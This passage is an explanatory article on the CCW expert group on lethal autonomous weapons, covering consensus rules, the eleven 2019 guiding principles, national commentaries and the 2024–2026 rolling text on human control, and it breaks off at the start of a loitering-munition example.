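# The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons and its 2019 guiding principles

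## The convention, the expert group and decision by consensus

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems is a diplomatic forum in Geneva where states discuss what rules, if any, should apply to weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms in war. The states that have joined the CCW (formally its High Contracting Parties, here "the parties") began informal talks on the subject in 2014, and the GGE took over in 2017. The group agreed on eleven short guiding principles in 2019 and a longer set of elements for a possible instrument in September 2026. The parties were to decide what should follow, including whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Their next review conference was due in November 2026.

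### The treaty and the law around it

States adopted the CCW in October 1980 and it entered into force in 1983. Its full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", meaning weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. The main text bans none of them. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a framework of general provisions, such as how states join and add new agreements, with the prohibitions in attached protocols. The five protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. A state that joins must accept at least two and can add others later, so the parties do not all have the same obligations.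 In July 2023 UNODA counted 126 parties to the CCW but only 97 to the fifth protocol.

The fourth protocol (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. UNODA presents it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties welcomed the continued absence of any confirmed use. The protocol is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is an inexact one, because a blinding laser is a single device with one purpose, while autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into a drone, a gun turret or a torpedo.

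The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL applies to every weapon, whether or not a protocol mentions it, and three of its rules bear on any attack:

- Distinction obliges the warring sides to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.
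- Precautions in attack oblige the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

All three require somebody to make a judgement, which is why autonomy raises a legal question at all. There is no agreed legal definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The common description, also used in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Weapons that roughly fit this description have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, has an automatic mode in which the radar searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, the computer works out which of them threaten the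 ship, and the gun fires. The crew can stop it but need not approve each shot, because they may have only seconds to respond to a missile. On the open sea, against a fast object heading for the ship, distinction is usually not hard, but it would be much harder for a weapon with the same independence that spent hours over a town.

### From informal talks to the 2023 mandate

At their annual meeting in 2013, the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. France held the chair and had proposed the meeting. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Angela Kane, who headed UNODA at the time, gives two reasons for using the CCW rather than the UN General Assembly. The CCW's structure made it easy to add a protocol on a new weapon.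 The CCW also works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision or a mandate, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority. Kane thought the consensus rule was clearly important to governments. If she was right, some of them chose the CCW partly because they could block its decisions.

The first informal meeting took place over four days in May 2014 under Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016. The meetings were for discussion and had no power to decide anything, and the chairs reported on their own responsibility. For the 2016 meeting, however, the parties allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus.

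The parties took up those recommendations at the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. Review conferences are the larger meetings, held about every five years, at which the parties examine the whole treaty. At this one, they decided to create an "open-ended" GGE, a UN term meaning that any party may take part. They named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and gave the group ten days to meet in 2017. The first week was to be in April if the money had arrived by 1 March, and otherwise in August, but it did not take place in either month. The GGE held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017, with half the meeting time the parties had planned.

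The parties have renewed the group's mandate ever since, with changes to its task. The group produced the guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, failed to agree on a substantive report in the next two years, and adopted a short one in 2022. In November 2023 the parties gave it a more definite task. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of their annual meeting quotes the mandate, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a binding protocol or a political declaration that creates no legal duty, so states that disagreed about the need for a treaty could work on the same text. The parties asked the group to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and to submit the result to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

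### How the group works

Despite its name, the GGE consists of government delegations that represent their states' positions, rather than independent specialists. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists seventy-three parties as participants that year. The European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with a dozen of its member organizations, and researchers from fifteen universities and institutes also attended.

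These outsiders can influence the talks but have no part in the decision. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) admit the ICRC as an observer so that states can draw on its expertise. Non-governmental organizations may attend public meetings and submit papers on matters they know about, and may speak if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the parties held their November 2024 annual meeting informally after Russia refused to confirm the rules without new limits on observers. Varella was writing for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns on the issue.

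The GGE usually meets for ten days a year, in two one-week sessions. Much depends on the chair, who drafts the report, hears comments on it, holds informal consultations between sessions and then revises it. For 2026 the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, planned to skip the general debate. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, delegations would comment on the text box by box and then focus on compromises where they disagreed. Agreeing on the report can take longer than the discussion it describes. In the second session of 2022, delegations spent parts of two days on the proposals and then worked on the draft report from Tuesday to Friday.

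After the GGE adopts a report, it submits the report to the parties at their annual meeting or at a review conference. Only the parties can endorse its conclusions, extend the mandate or open negotiations. Mostly the same governments sit in both bodies, so a state that becomes frustrated with a text, or changes its policy, has a second chance to object.

### What consensus means, and how a protocol comes about

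Consensus means that a decision passes without a vote when no participating state formally objects. It does not require unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, stress that a state may join a consensus while disagreeing with parts of the text, and may put its reservations on record. A state can also help adopt a treaty and never join it.

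At a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference in September 2026, the committee confirmed its rules of procedure by consensus. Delegates did not vote or have to state their agreement; it was enough that none objected. Russia's delegate said Russia could agree on the understanding that non-governmental organizations would keep to their fields of competence and make no accusations against states. If they did not, Russia would regard the decision as void. The chair took note of the remarks and asked whether the committee wished to confirm the rules, then declared, "I see no objections. It is so decided" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026).

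The legal basis for deciding by consensus is thin. The 2006 rules, which the parties used again in 2011, do not contain the word "consensus". Rule 34 refers decisions to Article 8 of the treaty, which does not contain it either. Article 8 provides that states shall adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and they had adopted the CCW by consensus. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), argued that the vagueness was deliberate. Some governments in 1980 had opposed a strict consensus rule and accepted consensus only because they had few objections to that particular text. Caughley accepted that a new protocol needs consensus but saw no reason why lesser decisions should, and thought that the mere possibility of a vote would produce better compromises.

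In practice, however, the parties have decided by consensus. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement at the Second Review Conference that they "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a decision by vote. Caughley's argument has little bearing on the GGE in any case, because the group's 2023 mandate expressly requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

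A new protocol has to meet a different threshold at each stage. Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any party may propose one. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference and invite all states. The parties can also consider a proposal at a review conference. Adoption requires consensus. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it binds only states that have consented.

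So a majority can start the process and twenty states can bring the resulting protocol into force, but any one state can block the text, even a state that would never have accepted it. The protocol would have little legal effect on such a state, but the state may still object to the standard because allies, courts and its own public could judge its conduct by a rule that most other countries had accepted. Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little without the countries that have the weapons. The US delegate made a version of this argument at the September 2026 meeting, praising the CCW as the place with "all of the key countries".

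### The dispute over new law

The states in the expert group agree that international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. At the time, the convention's 128 parties were entering the last year of the group's mandate.

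They argue that the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever the technology, so a weapon that cannot meet them is already unlawful to use and one that can needs no further ban. On this view, the useful work is to clarify how the existing rules apply. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that the answer to problems with conventional weapons lies "purely in full compliance" with IHL and the existing protocols. It also accused some governments and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, which it said were often invented, to push for prohibitions, and wanted those concerns balanced against states' legitimate defence interests.

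The states that want new binding rules answer that IHL took shape around human decisions. It places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, and in den Bosch told Reuters that these governments therefore see a gap in accountability. The GGE agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve such weapons, but individual responsibility is harder to establish. War-crimes law generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may have neither intended nor foreseen the particular strike that killed civilians. New Zealand argued in September 2026 that the characteristics of these weapons call for specific rules if IHL is to be upheld. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that machines must never have the authority to carry out life-and-death decisions without human intervention,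 which would rule out some weapons even if they hit only lawful targets.

Some governments take positions between wanting a treaty and wanting no new measures. Since 2018 the options before the GGE have also included a political declaration and further study of how people and machines should share tasks. In 2022 eleven countries, mostly Latin American, submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol. The same year, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a document on principles and good practices.

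The dispute reflects an underlying disagreement about what IHL already requires. Bruun and colleagues report that in the GGE's 2025 sessions, the ICRC, Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply, not as legal requirements. The ICRC, whose president called for a binding treaty that same year, thus sees more obligations in existing law than the United States, which considers that law sufficient. A new protocol requiring human control would largely write down a duty states already have in the ICRC's view, but would create a new duty in the US view.

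## The eleven guiding principles of 2019

States on both sides of this dispute agreed in 2019 on eleven guiding principles, which are lettered (a) to (k) and fill about a page. They could agree because the principles leave open how much human control the law requires. The text is annex IV of the GGE's 2019 report, and the parties to the CCW also attached it to the final report of their meeting that November.

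### How ten principles became eleven

Few delegations disputed most of the principles on the list. Some go back to the GGE's first report, in November 2017. According to Digital Watch's summary, the group concluded that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that states remain responsible for deploying them, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. By August 2018 it had ten such points. The group's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) presents them as "possible guiding principles", which the group affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

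The chair for 2019, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, tried to extend the list. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he arranged draft conclusions as sub-points under the ten principles in a paper for an informal meeting in May, and proposed some points as possible new principles in June. The GGE added only one principle, on human-machine interaction. It became (c), and the old (c) to (j) moved down a letter with their wording unchanged. The group also dropped the word "possible" from "possible guiding principles".

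Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, link the added principle on human-machine interaction to growing interest in human control, though the principle does not use that phrase. Most delegations used it, but Australia and the United States objected that people could read "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The US delegation preferred "human judgement", the term in its defence department's directive on autonomous weapons. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, an account for the campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, describes a final meeting that lasted until 3:08 a.m. and names France, Russia and the United Kingdom alongside the United States as opponents of the phrase. Peldán Carlsson and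 Boulanin report that the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone term at US insistence, over criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. The principle refers instead to "human-machine interaction", which was vague enough for everyone to accept.

The parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, they adopted the meeting's final report by consensus after considerable debate, but could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

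### What the principles ask of states

The table groups the principles by purpose and quotes the words on which each one turns.

| Purpose | Principle | In plain words | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | (a) | IHL covers every weapon, including any LAWS | "continues to apply fully" |
| | (e) | States check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all uses | "must be made" |
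| Responsibility | (b) | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, from design onwards | "must be retained" |
| | (d) | Somebody answers for the weapon, which stays within a human chain of command | "must be ensured" |
| Interaction | (c) | People and machines work together in ways that keep the weapon's use lawful | "should ensure" |
| Security and risk | (f) | Developers and buyers think about hacking, terrorists and the spread of the weapon | "should be considered" |
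| | (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation accompany design, testing and deployment | "should be part of" |
| Framing the debate | (h) | States consider whether the technology could help them obey the law | "consideration should be given" |
| | (i) | Policymakers do not treat machines as people | "should not" |
| | (j) | Talks and rules leave peaceful technology alone | "should not hamper" |
| | (k) | The CCW is a suitable place for the subject | "offers an appropriate framework" |

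"Must" occurs in three principles. In (d) and (e), the GGE tied it to states' existing obligations under international law, and in (b) to the point, on which delegations agreed, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. None of the eleven principles uses "shall", the usual word for a binding duty in treaties. "Should" marks a recommendation. "Should be considered" and "consideration should be given" are weaker still, because a government can follow (f) and (h) by considering the matter and changing nothing. Only (e) mentions states, so it is often unclear who has to act.

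Since the principles are not law, a state can "breach" them only in a loose sense, and even that is difficult. A government would contradict principle (a) by claiming that IHL does not cover some autonomous weapon. No state had argued this in the talks, according to Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36. A government that used such a weapon against civilians would violate IHL but could still affirm (a).

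Principle (e) repeats the duty to review new weapons in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. A party to the protocol that acquired a weapon without checking its legality would breach both (e) and the protocol. Other states can avoid the duty because (e) opens by referring to acting in accordance with their obligations. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) notes that the United States has not joined the protocol and does not regard the review duty as customary law, which would apply to it regardless. The United States does conduct reviews, as good practice. Austria pointed out in 2019 that states carry out these reviews at their own discretion, so the reviews do not develop any international standard.

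A government is unlikely to violate principle (b) or (d), because it would have to claim that nobody answers for a strike when a machine chose the target, or field a weapon outside any chain of command. The harder cases involve a state that has all its procedures in place. The US commentary holds that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time, and that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. An army could therefore investigate a strike that killed civilians, find nobody at fault and still comply with both principles. Moyes describes a related problem, in which an army makes a commander formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that the commander is not reasonably responsible for what it does.

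A state would breach principle (f) by ignoring the danger of hacking or theft, and (g) by leaving risk assessment out of a weapon's development altogether. Neither principle sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. In its commentary on (f), the United States cited a 2012 defence directive that already required safeguards against tampering. Moyes thinks (g) has more potential than the other principles because its wording is so casual. The risk assessments could cover the cumulative harm from a type of weapon, whereas IHL is applied to individual attacks.

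The framing principles mostly concern what governments do in negotiations. A delegation would go against (h) if it refused to consider that autonomy might spare civilians, for instance in munitions that deactivate themselves. Moyes attributes this principle mainly to the United States and objects to the suggestion that new weapons protect civilians, since at most they can be said to carry less risk than older ones. A state would breach (j) only if it proposed something like a treaty that restricted sensors in civilian cars. Moyes considers the worry behind (j) exaggerated, as the ban on blinding lasers clearly had no effect on civilian lasers. A state could contradict (k) by denying that the CCW is a suitable framework, but not just by taking the subject elsewhere, because the GGE called the CCW "an" appropriate framework and not the only one.

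Moyes and the US government agree on principle (i), which a delegation breaches if it drafts rules as if machines had duties. The US government says in its commentary that "smart" weapons cannot violate IHL any more than "dumb" ones can. Moyes criticises fellow opponents of autonomous weapons for arguing that machines cannot apply the proportionality rule, because this treats applying the rule as the machine's job.

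### Principle (c) and two armies

Two armies can both claim to comply with principle (c) even if most people would say that the first has much more control over its weapon than the second. For example, the first might have an operator watch a video feed and approve every strike, while the second might launch a drone that searches for a certain type of air-defence radar, attacks any that it finds within six hours, and has no radio link to its operators.

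The principle calls for human-machine interaction that keeps the use of the weapon lawful. This interaction "may take various forms" and can occur at "various stages of the life cycle", and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the setting and the weapon's capabilities. The first army can point to the operator's approval. The second can say that its engineers chose the type of target, its testers measured how often the drone mistook civilian equipment for a military radar, and its commander set the area and the time limit. The second army's people were involved at nearly all the points of human-machine interaction that the GGE listed in 2018, which run from political direction before development to an assessment after use.

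The US commentary supports the second army. It accepts weapons that select and attack targets their operator did not specifically intend to strike when activating them, provided the army uses them in an area that is itself a military objective or can rely on them to direct force at military objectives. The rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. The commentary suggests monitoring the weapon as one precaution, but it also suggests warnings and self-destruct mechanisms, which need no radio link.

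Other delegations would have ruled the drone out. According to the chair's summary for 2019, several thought that human control depends on being able to intervene after activation, while others replied that every weapon reaches a point where nobody can intervene. Delegations also disagreed about real-time supervision, which many existing weapons do not allow. The GGE did not write any of these positions into principle (c), though doing so could have settled the case.

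The second army's case would be weaker if it sent the drone over a city for a week, because (c) includes the operational context as a factor. But (c) contains no threshold, and Moyes notes that "operational context" could mean a particular operation or something as broad as use at sea. The first army is also open to criticism, because an operator with three seconds and a label on a screen may approve everything, and (c) sets no minimum standard for an approval. In practice, an army breaches (c) only when its people do so little that the weapon's use becomes unlawful, at which point it has already violated IHL. Compliance with (c) therefore depends on what IHL requires, and the ICRC and the United States disagree about that. The second army breaches (c) if IHL implicitly requires human control during an attack, but may well comply if it does not.

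### A political commitment without prohibitions

None of the eleven principles prohibits a weapon or a way of using one. The GGE did agree on a prohibition elsewhere in its 2019 report. According to Digital Watch, the report concludes that states must not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, which is also existing law.

The parties' endorsement gave the principles political weight but no legal force. States did not sign or ratify them, and set up no system for reporting on compliance. Governments and campaigners disagreed on whom the principles address. Moyes reads them as guidance for the GGE, because the introductory sentence concerns "the continued work of the Group" and two of the principles refer to policy measures that states have yet to write. The US government agrees that they are a foundation for the group's work but believes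 they can also guide states that develop and use the weapons.

Through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a loose grouping of governments, France and Germany attached the eleven principles to a declaration that encouraged states to promote them worldwide. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the GGE that foreign ministers had endorsed this declaration in September 2019, and that political declarations had merit but were not enough. Moyes said more bluntly that the two governments could now claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised, without changing a word of the principles.

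### The national commentaries of 2020

The GGE's new chair for 2020, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked states to explain in writing how they would put the principles into practice at home. The written responses became more important than planned because the pandemic disrupted the meetings. The GGE met only once that year, in September, with some delegates online and Russia absent.

Counts of the submissions differ. Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the next year's chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, counts 23 commentaries and working papers. Minor's *'Autonomous' weapons* (2020) counts 30. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 commentaries, including some by China, Israel, Russia, the United States and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Nine states, including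 Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, wrote one together.

Kārkliņš found six points that recurred in the commentaries:

- IHL applies to LAWS.
- The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to work out what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
- They need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Their legal reviews must take account of what is unusual about the technology.
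- The CCW remains the right framework.

Much of this repeats the principles. The point about human involvement, though, amounts to an admission that (c) was unfinished.

Many commentaries were more concrete than principle (c). By Minor's count, at least fourteen mentioned limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and at least fourteen mentioned technical means such as recall, supervision or self-destruction. More than ten dealt with whether users can predict a weapon's effects. Spain, Sweden and the nine states raised limits on types of target. Switzerland suggested limiting a weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target) according to its surroundings. Minor, who works for Article 36 and was looking for material for a treaty, acknowledges that states which mentioned a limit did not necessarily support Article 36's proposals.

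The old disagreements also returned. Bruun reports that Finland and France considered the principles ready for national use, whereas the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work on them. Brazil and a largely European group used the term "human control", while the United Kingdom and the United States preferred "human-machine teaming". At the September meeting, states did agree on three points, all of which the army with the radar-hunting drone could accept: human control is a means of complying with IHL, it depends heavily on context, and it extends over a weapon's whole life cycle.

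Gjorgjinski, who had returned as chair before the September meeting, summed up the session in April 2021. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists the elements that the chair thought might win consensus. One was that states "shall ensure" that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, which was much firmer than principle (c). Another was more permissive than principle (j) and would have protected military research as well as peaceful technology.

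### Criticism and defence

The main criticism of the principles is that they restate existing law and postpone the question of control. Moyes finds that (a) and (e) add nothing, and that (c) is useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Human Rights Watch told the GGE in September 2020 that the principles were insufficient to fulfil the group's mandate. Moyes also argues that affirming the obvious lets governments fill their statements with uncontested points and avoid harder subjects. One of these is human rights law, which the principles do not mention and which governs the use of force outside armed conflict, for example by the police.

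As a reading of the text, this is largely right. The reply is that the GGE needed some shared premises before it could negotiate anything contentious, and the principles fixed them. The ICRC (2019), which has since called for a treaty, welcomed the addition of (c). The parties' 2023 mandate told the group to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions, and its later texts do take up the three central principles:

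- From the premise in (a) that IHL applies, the GGE concluded in 2023 that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, as Digital Watch reports.
- The GGE's 2022 statement on state responsibility gave (b) a more exact legal form, in nearly the words that the United States had proposed in its commentary on (b).
- Where (c) had only called for interaction, the rolling text of November 2024 contained a provisional ban on using LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

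The reply is most convincing for (b), which can be traced from principle to commentary to agreed text. The group would probably have affirmed (a) anyway, since it had already done so in 2017. For (c), the GGE struck out the word "control" in 2019, and the word took five years to return in a draft rule.

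## From the rolling text to the agreed elements of September 2026

The draft rule of November 2024 was part of the rolling text, a set of elements that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, first proposed that summer. He assembled it from states' proposals and the group's earlier work, then revised it for two years as delegations commented. The GGE adopted the final version on 4 September 2026 in its report to the parties.

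Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, by Reaching Critical Will (2025), describes a joint statement that 42 states delivered on the last day of the September 2025 session. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number of states in favour rose from over forty to over seventy during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states and others joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, about half of all parties and far short of consensus. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had warned that the group might not reach agreement because states still differed over what a LAWS is and how to ensure human control.

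### Five parts and two tiers

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, which delegates called boxes:

- Part I describes what counts as a LAWS. The GGE called this a "characterization", a working description that does not commit states to a legal definition.
- Part II affirms that IHL applies fully to these weapons and places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".
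- Part III contains the prohibitions and regulations.
- Part IV covers a weapon's life cycle. It recommends legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily.
- Part V deals with accountability, including the chain of command, understandable controls and the investigation of incidents.

Part III follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate systems. The second tier allows all other LAWS but restricts how armies use them, for instance by limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates. This gives supporters of a treaty some outright bans and lets military powers keep most of what they are developing. On 3 September 2026, Switzerland's delegate said the final text had to preserve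 the two tiers, and the US delegate said the draft handled them well, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The UN produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so their exact wording is uncertain.

### What counts as a LAWS

The December text describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

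Delegations disagreed about whether "identify" was necessary. The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter. If a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets to qualify, an army might argue that its weapon falls outside the description because a person did some of the identifying. Sari points out that people always do some of it, since before launch they choose the category of target, build the profile that the sensors will look for and decide how close a match must be. Sari would have kept only "select" and "engage", with selection understood to include identification, but the GGE kept all three verbs.

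Where the word "lethal" belonged was harder to settle. Under the December text, a weapon remained a LAWS even if an army used it only to damage objects or injure people. The final report made loss of life part of the description. Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full, refers to a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator intervening and "in a way that results in loss of life".

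In den Bosch told a formal meeting on 4 September, a few hours before the group was due to adopt the report, how the wording should be read. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and he noted that the group had considered proposals to include them and had not adopted those proposals. A government therefore cannot exclude a drone that can kill by calling it an anti-radar weapon or sending it only against unmanned radars, though a quick reading of the text could suggest otherwise. His statement is not part of the paragraph, however, and a later subparagraph leaves room for states to change the characterization.

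Sari thinks that the new wording may cover too much. A military weather station, for example, might supply data to a missile battery. The old phrase, "functionally integrated", excluded such a station because the battery can fire without it, but "operating together" might include it. In a network of sensors and launchers, the components involved may also change from one strike to the next. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon but could feed data to one. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that they interpreted differently. In the EJIL: Talk! post, Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent, because engineers design integrated components to work together, while a looser combination can arise during an operation.

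### Human judgement and control

In another United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate called the paragraphs on human control "the heart of our discussion". The December text states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. Governments can read "needed" as a legal requirement if they believe IHL already requires human control, or as practical advice if they don't. The wording was already weaker than the provisional ban of November 2024.

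The text then lists measures that states "should" take, including a responsible chain of command and limits on target types and on the duration, area and number of attacks. The system should be unable to change its mission significantly by itself, for example through machine learning during an operation. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism to disable itself.

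The ICRC, Austria and Pakistan had argued in 2025 that IHL implicitly requires human control. In March 2026, Varella reports, Pakistan added that it did not matter whether the words already appeared in IHL, and that states should ask whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century. If governments accepted that test, they could agree on a requirement without first settling what the law requires. The ICRC likewise wanted the text to add measures specific to autonomous weapons as well as restate the law.

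The United States rejected the term "human control" at the same session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations considered too weak. Varella links the rejection to the US defence department's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that prohibits the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have hardened the US position but cannot have caused it, since the United States had already opposed the phrase in 2019.

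Russia objects less to the term "human control". Its delegate told the parties' preparatory meeting in September that human control was an important element in complying with IHL, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Türkiye accepted references to control and judgement on the understanding that they create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Agreement on the term "human control" would therefore not have produced a common standard.

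The word order appears to have changed in the final report. Türkiye's delegate, on 4 September, and the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, the following week, both spoke of "control and human judgement". If the transcripts are accurate, "human" now describes only the judgement, which would suit a government that objects to "human control".

### What the group dropped and softened

Much of the first tier repeats existing law, such as the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on attacks against civilians. The December text also prohibits LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC considers this a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The provisions that would have gone further were less successful, as the table shows.

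| Subject | December 2025 | June and July 2026 drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Still included | Removed on 3 September |
| Limiting LAWS to military objects | States should do so | Removed by July | Not among the main changes the chair announced |
| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate" | At a level that suits the context and the system | "Control and human judgement", as speakers put it |
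| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that operators and commanders understand its limits and effects | Its targeting functions must also be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand its use and effects |

The general rules of IHL mainly govern how armies use weapons, so a duty not to make or transfer unlawful LAWS would have been a significant addition. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph containing the duty and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. In August, the ICRC had listed the duty among the prohibitions the group had to retain. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, but none threatened to block the report over it.

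The limit to military objects disappeared earlier. The ICRC wanted to restore it as a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are unlikely to become civilian between the launch of a weapon and its strike. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, may be carrying schoolchildren later the same day. The December wording, read literally, would also have discouraged armies from using LAWS against people, since a soldier is not an object.

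The ICRC proposed an explicit ban on LAWS that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including attacks on soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces would use them. Neither the December text nor the July draft contained this ban, and the ICRC's law blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) still called for one in December.

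The 3 September revision softened other provisions. The chair deleted a reference to technology from a paragraph on the application of IHL, because not every rule applies to every weapon. He changed the wording on several duties to allow for states' different legal obligations. He also reduced one paragraph, probably the one on how states investigate incidents, to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

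The revisions weakened parts of the text, but in 2026 they also added requirements, missing from the December version, that targeting functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that terms in this part of the draft had no agreed meaning in IHL. In den Bosch kept the terms on 3 September because they mattered to many other states, and added an explanation of what they required.

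### A loitering munition searches for vehicles

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one to search a fixed area for an hour and attack vehicles that match a stored profile.

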